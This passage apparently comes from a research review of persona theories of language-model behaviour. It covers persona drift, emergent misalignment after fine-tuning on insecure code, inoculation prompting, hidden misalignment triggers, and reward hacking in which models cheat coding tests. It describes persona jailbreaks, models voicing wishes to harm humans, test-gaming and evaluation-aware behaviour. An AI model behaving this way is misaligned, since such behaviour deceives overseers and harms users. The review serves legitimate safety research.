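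In one case study, the first message told Qwen to play an information broker who helps with insider trading, and it began to give unethical advice. Requests for ordinary explanations then moved it back into the Assistant's range, where it refused the next harmful request in half of the repeated runs. The researchers took this as a sign that the Assistant is an attractor. This is only one conversation, but Qwen could not have returned to the Assistant's range if the collapse were permanent.

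Distance from the Assistant did go with some harm. In a separate test with 2,750 different openings, the model's position after the first turn had a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52 with its rate of harmful answers on the second. To test whether the position mattered causally, the researchers stopped the activations from falling below a threshold τ on the axis:

h ← h − v·min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here h is the activation vector, v is the axis, and ⟨h, v⟩ is the position of h along it. In Qwen and Llama, this cut harmful answers to persona-based jailbreaks by nearly 60% without lowering overall performance on four tests of ability. The study used simulated users and no frontier or reasoning models, so it provides little evidence of how often real conversations drift.

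### Where other conversations end up

In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied much longer conversations and did find drift in coding. After reading part of a real coding session, 17 of 23 models departed from the usual Assistant style by at least 0.30 points on a scale from 0 to 3. Typically, a model would name a favourite programming language instead of saying that it had no preferences, which is a much milder change than becoming a hostile alter ego. In the larger analysis of 57 sessions, the drift was present at the first measurement and then declined slightly, whereas a growing risk of collapse would have made it increase. A reminder of about 78 tokens largely restored the usual style. The measured size of the drift depended heavily on which model did the scoring.

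When an assigned persona fails, the model may revert to its default character. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) reviews earlier findings that models lose track of their instructions during a conversation and return to their default way of responding. In *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?*, Fraile Navarro (2026) investigated an agent called Paul, built on Claude Opus 4.5, that had begun to refer to Paul as somebody else. The software had stopped sending the persona's description after the first turn. When Fraile Navarro reproduced this fault and added automated status checks, the persona failed in 37 of 40 sessions, compared with none of 20 when the description was present on every turn. Many of the affected agents identified themselves as Claude. Increasing the number of checks from one to fifteen did not make failure more likely, and the persona returned in all ten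 sessions in which the description was restored.

Conversations between models can also settle into stable states. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns. Copies of the same model settled into a style characteristic of that model whatever the topic, even when they weren't assigned opposing roles. The paper also describes Anthropic's finding that over 90% of conversations between copies of Claude Opus 4 moved through philosophy and mutual gratitude towards symbolic messages. Nardo was right that long conversations can have attractors, but these attractors are not the opposites of the characters developers intended.

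### A poor forecast and a useful warning

The claim of one-way collapse was specific enough to test, and the evidence so far contradicts it as a general rule. A commenter on Nardo's post made a better forecast, that collapse either wasn't real or would mostly disappear once models had trained on many conversations in which an AI assistant corrects itself after small lapses. The later returns to the Assistant fit this forecast, although none of the studies shows that such data caused them.

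The idea drew attention away from this by focusing on exact opposites and making recovery seem impossible. Nardo concluded that, if the theory was correct, human feedback was "irreparably inadequate" for alignment, which went far beyond the evidence. By July 2023 the forum's own reference entry, *Waluigi Effect*, defined the term only as how easily a prompt can switch a chatbot to an opposite personality. That definition is easier to defend, but it drops the claims about training and inevitable collapse that made the theory testable.

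The argument holds up better as a warning about hidden characters. If a bad character shows itself on only one turn in a thousand, 20 turns without bad behaviour lower its weight from 10% to just 9.8%, and it takes about 2,400 such turns to reach 1%. A short test is therefore weak evidence against a bad character that is pretending to be good. In a related warning about training, Marks and colleagues say that teaching an Assistant to deny having emotions or moral status could lead the model to portray it as a character who is lying, or who resents its developer.

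## Emergent misalignment: predicted, or explained afterwards?

In February 2025, Betley and colleagues reported that training on a narrow task could change a chatbot's general behaviour. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI chat model, on 6,000 coding requests paired with answers that contained security flaws. Afterwards, the model sometimes praised dictators, recommended crimes or expressed a wish to harm humans when asked about subjects unrelated to code. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. The finding has since become the main evidence for the view that training selects a character.

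### Insecure code and a harmless reason for it

Betley and colleagues had another language model score each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and, to exclude gibberish, at least 50 for coherence. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that 20% of answers were misaligned on eight selected questions, but only 6% on 48 questions that the researchers had registered in advance. The lower figure better indicates how widely the behaviour spread.

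In a control experiment, the answers contained the same flawed code, but the users asked for it as material for a security course. Training on this version produced almost no broad misalignment. The effect therefore depended on what the request implied about why the assistant was writing the code, as well as on the flaws themselves. Developers later used the same idea in a training method called inoculation prompting.

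*Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2026) notes that experts failed to predict the result in a pre-registered survey. Owain Evans, one of Betley's co-authors, said on the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2026 that he knew of no theoretical model or conceptual argument that had pointed to it. The picture of a language model as a mixture of authors was more than two years old by the time of the experiment.

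### What sort of character would write this?

The persona selection model appeared a year after the experiment. According to Marks and colleagues, pre-training gives a language model a distribution over personas, which includes many hypotheses about what the Assistant is like. Each training example, an input x with an answer y, is evidence that raises the weight of hypotheses under which the Assistant would answer x with y and lowers the weight of the rest. To predict the effect of an example, we ask what sort of character would give that answer, and expect the Assistant to become more like that character. Someone who slips a flaw into a stranger's code may be malicious, subversive or sarcastic, and would probably behave that way in other situations.

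An illustration with invented numbers shows what the forecast depends on. Suppose the Assistant could be malicious, careless or obedient, with prior weights of 0.1%, 9.9% and 90%. When a user asks for ordinary code, the malicious character writes an insecure answer with probability 0.6, the careless one with probability 0.3 and the obedient one with probability 0.01. Bayes' rule then gives these weights:

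| Insecure examples | Malicious | Careless | Obedient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 9.9% | 90% |
| 1 | 1.5% | 76% | 23% |
| 3 | 7.5% | 92.5% | 0.03% |
| 5 | 24% | 76% | under 0.01% |
| 7 | 56% | 44% | under 0.01% |
| 10 | 91% | 9% | under 0.01% |

If the user asks for insecure code for a class, all three characters would supply it. The examples are then not evidence about which character is writing, so the weights on the characters don't change. This explains the control result.

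The main result is less robust. If we swap the first two probabilities, so that careless people are the more likely source of such code, the malicious character's weight is only about 0.001% after ten examples. The same theory would then predict a sloppy programmer with no ill will. A commenter on the essay by Marks and colleagues made this objection, arguing that most people who write insecure code are well meaning but badly trained, so the persona view could also have explained a model that stayed harmless. A co-author replied that the flaws in the training data appear for no apparent reason and look malicious, and that counting a harmless model as support for the persona view would have been wrong.

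This disagreement is about two probabilities that nobody had measured before the experiment. The same author added that emergent misalignment had been a substantial reason to take personas more seriously after earlier scepticism, so it can't also count as a prediction.

The size of the effect doesn't follow from the illustration either. Each example doubles the odds that the Assistant is malicious rather than careless, so after 6,000 examples it would almost certainly be malicious. If a malicious character always gave misaligned answers, a 20% rate of misaligned answers would correspond to fewer than five examples. We could account for the difference by supposing that the malicious character often hides its intentions, or that 6,000 similar examples count as only a few independent ones, but either assumption adds a parameter that someone would have to fit.

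Harmless versions of the experiment are harder to dispute. Marks and colleagues describe a model that Betley and other researchers trained to use archaic names for birds. It then answered other questions as if it were living in the 19th century, saying for instance that there were 38 US states. Qureshi, who interviewed Evans for the podcast, describes another model whose training data included 90 innocuous facts about a person's life, such as a favourite composer. The facts matched Adolf Hitler, and after training the model identified itself as him.

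It is hard to think of a plausible modern author who always uses outdated bird names, and the commenter conceded that this case would be difficult to explain the other way. A few such names could also outweigh a very low prior for 19th-century authors. These experiments show more clearly than the insecure code experiments that a model can pick up an author's unstated traits. But they too came before the essay and helped convince at least one of its authors.

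### A truthful persona in 2023

The closest earlier argument was about truthfulness. In *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) asked how a model could tell true statements from false ones when its training text contains both without labels. They proposed a two-level mixture in which a persona generates a group of agents, such as news organisations or conspiracy websites, and each agent generates text. No agent is right about everything, but truthful agents share a similar style and many beliefs. A model can therefore use what an agent says about one topic to predict how truthful it will be about another.

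For example, suppose truthful agents are right 90% of the time on every topic, untruthful ones are right 10% of the time, and both kinds are equally common. After an agent makes one true statement, the chance that it is truthful rises from 50% to 90%, and the chance that it is right about an unrelated topic rises from 50% to 82%. If truthfulness on one topic had nothing to do with truthfulness on others, the second chance would stay at 50%.

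Joshi and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning Alpaca, an early instruction-tuned model, on questions about common misconceptions. They used 80% of the questions for training and kept 164 for testing, and knowing one answer did not help with the others. Training on true answers raised the share of truthful replies from 39% to 74%, while training on false answers lowered it to 10%. The improvement also extended to whole categories of questions that the researchers had left out. Training on ordinary trivia or search queries did not make the model more truthful.

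On a separate collection of misconceptions, true answers raised the share only from 54% to 59%, which is within the margin of error, and false answers lowered it to 31%. "No" was also often the right answer on the test, so some of the improvement may have come from learning to reject the premise of a question.

In a second experiment, Joshi and colleagues controlled the training text by training small transformers on equations "written" by named agents. Each of four operators had a true and a false meaning. In one version, two agents mostly used the true meaning for all four operators and a third mostly used the false one. In the other version, each of these agents was truthful about only two operators, with little overlap. Four new agents appeared with three of the operators, and the researchers tested which meaning the model gave the fourth. In the first version, where the original agents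 were consistent across operators, the model extended a new agent's truthfulness or untruthfulness to the fourth operator. In the second, it gave mostly false results even for the most truthful new agent.

This is good evidence that behaviour spreads between topics along correlations in the training data, and the experiment could have shown otherwise. Fine-tuning on false answers also came close to emergent misalignment, sixteen months before the experiment with insecure code. But the experiment trained and tested the same trait. Going from insecure code to praise of dictators requires a link between different traits. The model of truthful personas does not specify which traits go together, so Joshi and colleagues deserve credit for the mechanism but not for predicting emergent misalignment.

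Later work suggests that the mechanism depends on the task. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) varied how much of a synthetic pre-training set showed the misaligned version of each task, from 32.5% to 100%, then briefly trained the models on the misaligned version of one task in one domain. For an easy task, the share in pre-training hardly affected how far the behaviour spread. For a hard one, the spread to other domains, relative to the change in the trained domain, rose from about 0.20 to 0.37. If pre-training correlations alone determined the spread, it should have changed for the easy task too.

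### Villains and sarcasm inside the network

If fine-tuning selects a character from pre-training, traces of that character should already exist in the original model. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) looked for these traces in GPT-4o. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network, on GPT-4o's activations for pre-training text. It broke the activations down into 2.1 million features, only a few of which are active at a time.

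The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and on wrong advice in areas such as health, law and car maintenance, and every dataset produced broad misalignment. They then selected 1,000 features whose activity had risen on test questions and steered the original model with each one. The feature with the strongest effect was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, so they called it the "toxic persona". Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models suppressed them. The change in this feature alone separated all the misaligned models from the aligned ones.

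The feature's activity also gave an early warning, because it had already risen substantially when only 5% of the training data was bad and the misalignment score was still zero. Misaligned answers appeared once 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. The written reasoning of OpenAI's o3-mini gave more direct evidence of a character. After the researchers rewarded the model for wrong answers, its reasoning sometimes mentioned adopting a "bad boy" persona.

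The method is biased towards finding that the character existed before fine-tuning. An autoencoder trained on pre-training text describes every change using features found in that text, so it would easily miss something that fine-tuning had created. This objection does not apply to the steering results, which show that existing features are enough to cause the behaviour.

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) repeated the analysis on four open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. Fine-tuning on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice made 17% to 35% of the models' answers misaligned. Steering Gemma 3 27B with a single feature that responds to requests for an "evil" assistant raised the rate to 62%. In three of the models, steering with randomly chosen features from the same pool almost never had such an effect.

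They then searched a million web documents for those that activated the harmful features most strongly. Many were about villains, domination or manipulation, and those that activated the sarcasm features contained mockery on all sorts of subjects. If these documents had taught the model its bad characters, training on them again might bring those characters out. But fine-tuning on this human-written text gave a misalignment rate of at most 4.6%, and about a third of the answers from the model with that rate were incoherent.

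When GPT-4o-mini turned the same material into new pairs of instructions and responses, the rate rose to 10.4% in Gemma 3 and 10.8% in Gemma 2, with fewer than 10% of answers incoherent. Pairs based on random documents had a weaker effect, so the content mattered as well as the format. Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may attach an existing persona to the role of the Assistant. A villainous answer to a user would then be much stronger evidence about the Assistant than a story about a villain. A simple mixture of authors leaves out this distinction. The experiment also doesn't show whether the question-and-answer format or the machine-written style caused the increase.

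### Fine-tuning as conditioning

A stronger version of the persona account holds that fine-tuning is conditioning, which means that it changes a model only as Bayes' rule would if the training examples were observations:

P_after(answer | question) = Σ P_before(answer | question, character) · P(character | training data)

Training changes the weights on the characters but not how each character behaves. Marks and colleagues make a weaker claim. They accept that post-training can refine the Assistant and teach it new skills, but argue that the shifts in persona caused by training "can be regarded as conditioning".

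Their main evidence comes from *Persona Vectors* (2025), in which Chen, Arditi and colleagues made steering vectors, called persona vectors, for the character traits of evil, sycophancy and a tendency to hallucinate. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that an automated procedure can build such a vector from a description of the trait in ordinary language. Adding a vector produced the trait. Training data, system prompts and examples in the prompt could all move the model along the same vector.

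This shows that prompts and training affect a common representation, but not that they do so by Bayes' rule. Almost any process that made a model more malicious would probably show up along a vector for malice. Vetter and colleagues note that other researchers have produced broad misalignment by putting narrow harmful examples in a prompt, without any fine-tuning, which is a closer parallel.

A more easily tested implication of conditioning is that the order of the training data should make no difference, because Bayes' rule gives the same result whatever order the evidence comes in. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) trained a model on harmful advice and on 600 examples in which the assistant claimed to be conscious. Compared with training on harmful advice alone, adding the consciousness claims afterwards led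 the model to give fewer harmful answers and rate itself as less misaligned. Adding them first hardly changed its harmful answers and led it to rate itself as more misaligned.

Wang and colleagues found a similar imbalance. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code, then brought its misalignment score down to 0.1% with about 120 examples of secure code. If evidence simply added up, each secure example would have to count roughly 50 times as much as an insecure one. Correct health advice worked almost as well, reducing the score to 0.5%, although it contained no evidence about code.

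So fine-tuning is not exactly conditioning. A looser version of conditioning, in which recent examples count for more, could fit both results, much as discounting old coin flips improved the fit to in-context predictions. Before this version could forecast anything, researchers would need to measure its discount rate on one set of training runs and test it on another.

### A subspace fixed before training

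Nadaf tested the persona account of what causes emergent misalignment against a rival. On the persona, or inference, account, the model treats bad data as evidence about their author and uses its idea of that author everywhere. On the rival accumulation account, training pushes the weights in directions that help with the narrow task, and some of those directions happen to affect other behaviour.

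Nadaf had Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct read identical answers after two system prompts, one describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and the other as carefully cautious. Because the answers were identical, any difference in activations reflected who was supposed to be speaking. Nadaf used these differences to compute a subspace of four directions, out of 5,120, for each of four subjects. The subspaces overlapped 657 times as much as random ones would.

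Nadaf chose the subspace before using it in any harmful fine-tuning. Ordinary fine-tuning on bad advice produced 27.7% misaligned answers. Removing the subspace from the activations throughout training reduced this to zero, while removing a random subspace of the same size left it at 27.5%. Adding the subspace to the original model also produced misaligned answers, and larger additions produced more of them, up to 45.4%. The persona account could have failed this test, because a subspace chosen in advance could easily have had no effect.

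Removing the subspace also stopped the model from learning the narrow task. A measure of how far it gave the bad advice it was being trained on fell from 0.90 to zero. The intervention may therefore have blocked the ability to portray any bad character, or even to learn the task at all, rather than misalignment specifically. Removing the subspace after training instead eliminated only about a third of the misalignment.

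Two other results count against the inference account. Nadaf reasoned that the account's strongest form implies a flat direction, along which the persona could move without making the model worse at its original task. Nadaf found no such direction, and the loss curved about seven times as steeply along the persona directions as along random ones.

The second result is that the finding from the harmless control, an educational version of the insecure code, did not reproduce. At the first training step, insecure code pushed the model towards misaligned answers slightly more than the educational version did. After 375 steps, however, the models trained on insecure code gave 1.8% to 5.2% misaligned answers, and those trained on the educational version gave 4.5% to 8.0%. Misalignment was weak in these runs, so the reversal may mean little, but the persona explanation relies heavily on this control.

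### One character or several?

Wang and colleagues found that misaligned models behaved differently depending on their training data, whereas a single malicious character should behave much the same way whichever dataset brought it out. Models trained on insecure code were more likely to mention a desire for control, while those trained on bad advice were more likely to give users harmful advice. Obviously wrong advice led to more absurd or satirical answers than subtly wrong advice did. Six of the ten features with the strongest effects concerned sarcasm or something close to it. Steering with the toxic persona made the model recommend illegal acts more often but did not increase factual errors, and no single feature reproduced the behaviour of any fine-tuned model.

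Weckauff and colleagues tested whether a misaligned model also describes itself as misaligned. They fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B Instruct on six datasets and asked each version whether a description of an aligned or a misaligned AI system fitted it better. They also asked 350 other questions, ten times each, and counted the response to a question as harmful if any of the ten answers was harmful.

| Training data | Chose the misaligned description | Questions with a harmful answer |
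|---|---|---|
| Financial, medical and sports advice | 96–100% | 87–93% |
| Insecure code | 0% | 65% |
| Legal advice | 0% | 92% |
| Security advice | 0% | 97% |

The models also had to pick their own answer from a pair. The one trained on risky financial advice correctly picked 99% of its most harmful answers. The one trained on insecure code picked its own answer 97% of the time when that answer was harmless, but only 14% of the time when it was very harmful. In a preliminary analysis, the directions for harmful behaviour and self-assessment were nearly perpendicular in every model, which suggests that training can change one without the other.

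A supporter of the persona account could say that the legal advice produced a liar and the medical advice an open villain. Marks and colleagues allow for this, since they expect a distribution over Assistants rather than one consistent character. But we could not have predicted from the two datasets which one would produce the liar. If researchers choose the character after seeing the behaviour, the theory can fit any combination of harm and self-description.

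Misalignment also varies by question within a single model. In the run with a 27.7% misalignment rate, Nadaf found no misaligned answers on 25 of 83 groups of questions and a rate of nearly half on others. The forum post *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment* reports that training on fiction or financial data caused only traces of misalignment, limited to certain types of question, and concludes that the supposed evil persona is inconsistent. A mixture of characters can produce uneven rates, because a villainous character may still give harmless answers on some subjects. Predicting the pattern would require first measuring how each character answers each question.

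### Accounts that need no character

Evans offered a simpler explanation in an April 2025 talk, *Emergent Misalignment*. He argued that training rewards malicious behaviour in one area and applies no pressure to stay aligned in others, so nothing stops the change from spreading. Soligo and colleagues give a reason why it would spread. They found that a model can learn to misbehave only on the narrow task, but that misbehaving in general is a more stable and efficient solution. On this account, training produces general harmfulness because it is easier to learn, whether or not the model represents a harmful person.

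A third account, as Vetter and colleagues describe it, is geometric. Models store more features than they have dimensions, so features overlap, and training on a dataset strengthens both the features it uses and any toxic features close to them. Researchers can test this theory on the original model by measuring which datasets have features near the toxic ones before training on any of them.

General drift from fine-tuning explains part of the measured rise in the probability of misaligned answers, but not the misaligned answers that models write freely. In one of Nadaf's experiments, harmless training data from four subjects raised the probability of a set of misaligned answers nearly as much as harmful data did. But when the models wrote freely, they gave misaligned answers 26.9% of the time after training on the harmful data and 1.0% after training on the harmless data. Nadaf also cites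 work by Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) in which emergent misalignment mostly failed to appear in open models. The right explanation has to account for its absence in those models, and none of the theories included a rule for which models would be unaffected.

The rival accounts have more trouble explaining why training on old bird names changes a model's answer about the number of US states. An efficient general solution for harmfulness doesn't explain this, whereas an inference about the author does so directly. The persona account has more trouble explaining a model that gives harmful answers but consistently describes itself as aligned. There may be two different processes, with inference about an author occurring in some datasets and a general shift towards harm in others.

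Forecasting may not require settling this. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that a model's activations on the test questions, recorded before any narrow fine-tuning, could predict how aligned its answers to individual questions would be afterwards. Their method does not involve naming a character.

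## Changing what training data say about the character

If training examples are evidence about the Assistant's character, a developer should be able to change what a model learns from a bad answer without changing the answer. The control for the insecure-code experiment suggested this was possible, since the same flawed code caused almost no broad misalignment when users had asked for it. Researchers have since built training methods on this idea, and these methods could have failed if the idea were wrong.

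The best-known method is inoculation prompting. Developers keep the bad answers in the training data, add an instruction that asks for them, and leave the instruction out when people use the model. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) and Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) both proposed it in October 2025, in papers with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting*.

### The expected effect

Each training example multiplies the odds that the character is bad by the likelihood ratio of the example's answer. That ratio depends on the prompt, and inoculation changes only the prompt. Suppose again that a malicious character writes insecure code with probability 0.6 and an obedient one with probability 0.01, a ratio of 60. An instruction that raises the obedient character's probability to 0.5 lowers the ratio to 1.2. Ten examples then multiply the odds of malice by about 6, instead of by more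 than 10¹⁷.

If the model is taken literally, this is still not enough. If the prior odds of malice are one in a thousand, the ratio for each example has to stay below about 1.001 for malice to remain the less likely explanation after 6,000 examples. No ordinary instruction could make the two probabilities that close. If rough instructions work, thousands of similar examples must count for far less than the same number of independent ones would.

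The looser version of the argument has three testable implications. Instructions that bring out the bad behaviour more strongly should protect better, unrelated instructions should not protect at all, and the model should still learn whatever else the answers teach.

### Cheating code, flattery and capital letters

Wichers and colleagues fine-tuned small open models on four datasets, each of which taught a useful skill along with a flaw. In one, every solution to a programming problem cheated by returning the output that a visible test expected. They added an instruction to cheat in this way to the training prompts, and tested four versions of it. With two of the four, Qwen-2-7B solved more problems correctly after training than before, probably because it had learned to follow instructions and format code without picking up the cheating. All four did better than a baseline that trained on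 the unmodified prompts and added a safety instruction only at test time. Unrelated instructions, such as one to avoid C#, did much worse than the instructions to cheat.

In the second dataset, restaurant reviews that mentioned ambience always had high scores. An instruction describing this false pattern recovered most of the accuracy that Llama 3 8B otherwise lost when the test reversed the pattern. Instructions that attributed the pattern to food or shoe size helped much less. On a third dataset, of toxic but persuasive Reddit replies, four of five instructions reduced harassment compared with the baseline.

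The method was less reliable for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users who are wrong. In the training data, users always had the right answer to an arithmetic problem, so Gemma 2B learned to agree with them. Telling it during training to "behave" as if the user's solution was correct reduced this tendency, but changing "behave" to "respond" removed much of the benefit. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* reports that on a rebuilt version of the task, inoculated models rarely corrected the user.

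Wichers and colleagues also measured how strongly each instruction brought out the flaw before training. In four of five cases, this correlated with how well the instruction protected the model, with coefficients of 0.57 to 0.90. In the fifth, none of the instructions made the original Qwen model cheat, yet they still protected it. The measurement may have been too coarse, since counting cheats in a sample would miss a rise from one in a billion to one in ten thousand.

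The method requires developers to know the flaw in advance. In preliminary experiments, its effect also weakened with longer training, and two of the six models became more willing to misbehave when asked to.

Tan and colleagues tested whether an instruction in the training prompts could stop a model from learning one trait while still letting it learn another. They trained GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. When the prompts included an instruction to speak Spanish, the model later answered other questions in English, often in capitals. When the instruction was to use capitals, it later answered in Spanish with normal capitalisation.

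They also used three datasets that cause emergent misalignment: insecure code, cheating on tasks, and odd but harmless tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. Telling the model during training that it was a "malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced misaligned answers in all three cases. The result for the odd tastes is surprising because nothing in those answers is malicious. Tan and colleagues suggest that the model still interprets them as showing ill intent.

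### An explanation without characters

Wichers and colleagues derived similar predictions from a formula that does not mention characters. They scored traits such as playfulness from 0 to 100 and wrote the effect of inoculated training, measured without the instruction, as

change in trait = k · (level in the training answers − level the instruction produces before training)

Here k is the share of the learned change that carries over to prompts without the instruction. Suppose a model scores 10 on the trait, the training answers score 90, the instruction alone raises the model's score to 80, and k is 1. Inoculated training then raises the trait by 10 points, because the instruction has already brought the model close to the training answers. Ordinary training would raise it by 80.

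In a test with GPT-4.1 mini, k was close to 1 across 32 combinations of traits, training answers and instructions, though slightly lower for the largest changes. The formula also explained a failure in which inoculating against playfulness stopped the model from learning empathy. This happened because the instruction to be playful had already made the model's answers more empathetic.

Both accounts predict that stronger instructions work better, so this success does not favour the persona account. A better test is whether the model keeps the narrow behaviour once the instruction is gone. If an obedient Assistant wrote flawed code only because the prompt called for it, it should go back to writing secure code. Tan and colleagues found that inoculated models and models trained on the educational version both continued to write insecure code without being asked. The formula can explain the result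 for inoculated models if the instruction to be evil produced general malice more readily than security flaws. The educational result is hard to explain under either account, because those users had explicitly requested flawed code.

Another experiment used lists of numbers written by a copy of GPT-4.1 that was told to love owls. Training on these lists raised the share of "owl" answers to questions about a favourite animal from about 10% to 25%. An instruction to hate owls prevented the change, but an instruction to love birds did not. Hating owls would not explain numbers written by an owl lover, so this result fits poorly with the idea that the model infers a character from its training data. Tan and colleagues suspect that the training made the word "owl" itself more prominent.

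### Does the instruction become a trigger?

The instruction might also work as a trigger, with the model learning to behave badly only when that text is present. If so, any fixed text should have this effect, removing the text should suppress good traits as well as bad ones, and restoring it should bring the bad behaviour back.

Tan and colleagues found evidence against this as a complete explanation. When the model was trained on insecure code, neither a meaningless string nor a bland instruction of similar wording protected it. The researchers also trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer in German as "Alice" and in Spanish as "Bob", and then trained it on German answers with the instruction "You are Alice." As Bob, it still answered in Spanish. Without the first stage of training, it answered in German as Bob too, despite the same instruction. The instruction's effect therefore depended on what the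 model had learned about Alice, which would not matter if the instruction were a simple trigger.

*Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* (2026) found more evidence for the trigger explanation. It repeated seven of the earlier set-ups with irrelevant sentences in the training prompts, such as a fact about the rotation of Venus. In most set-ups, these sentences suppressed some of the traits the model would otherwise have shown. Fixed inoculation instructions also often suppressed the trait the researchers wanted to keep.

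The post then used thousands of rewordings of each instruction, so that the model could not tie its behaviour to one phrase. If the instruction worked only through what it implied about the character, rewording should have made little difference. Rewording usually restored the wanted trait, but it often restored much of the unwanted one too, and on insecure code it removed the protection entirely. Each result came from a single training run, so the effect sizes are uncertain. The post concludes that triggers explain part of the benefit in some settings, but that when inoculation works well, it mainly does what its inventors intended.

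In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) looked for triggers in models that seemed safe in ordinary tests. They added cues from the training data to the usual questions about unrelated subjects.

| Training data | Model | Misaligned, ordinary questions | Cue | Misaligned, with cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% insecure code, 80% harmless chat | GPT-4o | under 0.4% | Answer as a Python string | 22.3% |
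| 20% insecure code, 80% harmless chat | GPT-4.1 | under 2.1% | Answer as a Python string | 31.2% |
| Insecure code requested for teaching | GPT-4.1 | near 0% | Request for class materials | 7.1% |

The last row changes how to interpret the original control. The educational version had seemed to prevent broad misalignment, but in GPT-4.1 it had partly hidden the misalignment. The cue had almost no effect on GPT-4o, where only 0.3% of answers were misaligned.

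The persona account can explain why an inoculated model misbehaves when it is given the exact instruction again, since an obedient Assistant plays an evil one if told to. The account less easily explains the other triggers that Dubiński and colleagues found. After inoculation against insecure code, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers when its system prompt described it only as truth-seeking. The same prompt had no such effect on the original model.

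They also trained models on the dataset of innocuous facts about Hitler's life, with an added instruction to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. When tested without the instruction, most of these inoculated models rarely or never called themselves Hitler, while models trained without it did so in 31% of answers. When tested with it, the inoculated models did so nearly 100% of the time. They also did so at substantial rates when told never to adopt an unexpected character. An inference about the speaker should have made the persona less likely in that case, so the words the two instructions shared seem to have mattered more than their meaning. A different inoculation instruction did not have this problem, and only very similar wording brought the persona back.

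If the inoculation instruction acted only as a trigger, inoculation would offer no protection when the instruction was in the test prompt. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* reports that protection partly persisted even then. In its three 6.9-billion-parameter models, strong inoculation cut misaligned answers from about 7% to 0.2–0.3% and worked better than placebo instructions. The evidence therefore supports a mixture of processes, in proportions that vary with the dataset and wording. In *Sealing Conditional Misalignment in Inoculation Prompting*, Gautam and Shah (2026) reduced the remaining triggered misalignment with consistency training, which teaches a model to respond the same way to different versions of a prompt.

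### Permission to cheat in reinforcement learning

The experiments described so far fine-tuned models on fixed answers. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) studied inoculation in reinforcement learning, where the model learns from its own attempts. According to Dubiński and colleagues, the models in MacDiarmid's study learned to cheat on coding tasks in a realistic training set-up and became more broadly misaligned. Telling the models that cheating was acceptable reduced this broader misalignment by 75% to 90%. The instruction was present during both the attempts and the training updates, but not in the tests.

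Later safety training only partly fixed models that had already learned to cheat. Training on chat-like prompts eliminated the misalignment in chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained in some tests where the model acted as an agent.

The timing of the permission also mattered. When MacDiarmid and colleagues added it to finished attempts and fine-tuned a model on the result, misalignment persisted, especially in agentic tests. Permission should excuse the cheating equally well whenever a researcher adds it. The persona account can explain the difference only if attempts made without permission contain other signs of bad intent, such as in the model's written reasoning.

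To find out why inoculation had worked so well in reinforcement learning, Dubiński and colleagues imitated parts of that training with fine-tuning. They trained GPT-4.1 to give obviously wrong answers to trivia questions, with an instruction that asked for wrong answers. When another model had written the training answers, the instruction later triggered misalignment in 21.6% of answers to other questions. When GPT-4.1 had written the training answers itself, the rate was 11.6%, and instructions with similar or opposite meanings no longer triggered any misalignment. Using self-written answers also helped DeepSeek-V3.1 but not Qwen3-32B.

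Adding written reasoning to the training answers also reduced triggered misalignment. In DeepSeek-V3.1, the rate was 3.1% with the reasoning, 6.3% with only its empty markers, and 18.4% in an earlier experiment with neither. Dubiński and colleagues suggest that the reasoning supplies an innocent motive, but most of the drop occurred with the empty markers alone.

They also propose that inoculation works less well the more strongly pre-training links a behaviour to bad character. In their experiments, it worked least well for Hitler, better for insecure code and best for wrong trivia answers, as the rule predicts. But they proposed the rule after seeing these results, and the three experiments differed in many other ways.

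### Descriptions of AI in the training text

Developers can also describe the Assistant directly. Marks and colleagues treat such descriptions as the same kind of evidence as examples of its behaviour. They cite an experiment by Berglund and colleagues (2023), who trained a model on many rewordings of the statement that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German. According to Marks and colleagues, the model replied in German when told to respond as Pangolin, although nobody had trained it on examples of German replies. Hua and colleagues (2025) trained a model on documents stating that it added certain annotations to its Python code only during evaluations. The model then added them when it could tell it was being evaluated.

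Copying can't explain these results, because the training text described the behaviour without showing it. But explaining them doesn't require a rich character either, since a model could recall a fact about the name in its prompt and act on it, much as it would follow an instruction.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested the idea on a much larger scale. They trained four models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on about 550 billion tokens each, changing only the text about AI. One model was trained on the ordinary data, and another on data filtered to remove most discussion of AI. The other two were trained on the ordinary data plus about 1% of synthetic documents about AI systems in high-stakes situations. The AI systems behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

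The researchers then asked the models what an AI assistant would do in 4,174 situations, each with an aligned action and a misaligned one, such as avoiding shutdown. They wrote synthetic documents for one set of questions and held back another set to see whether the effect spread to it. The table shows how often the models chose the misaligned action before post-training.

| Text about AI | Questions with matching documents | Held-back questions |
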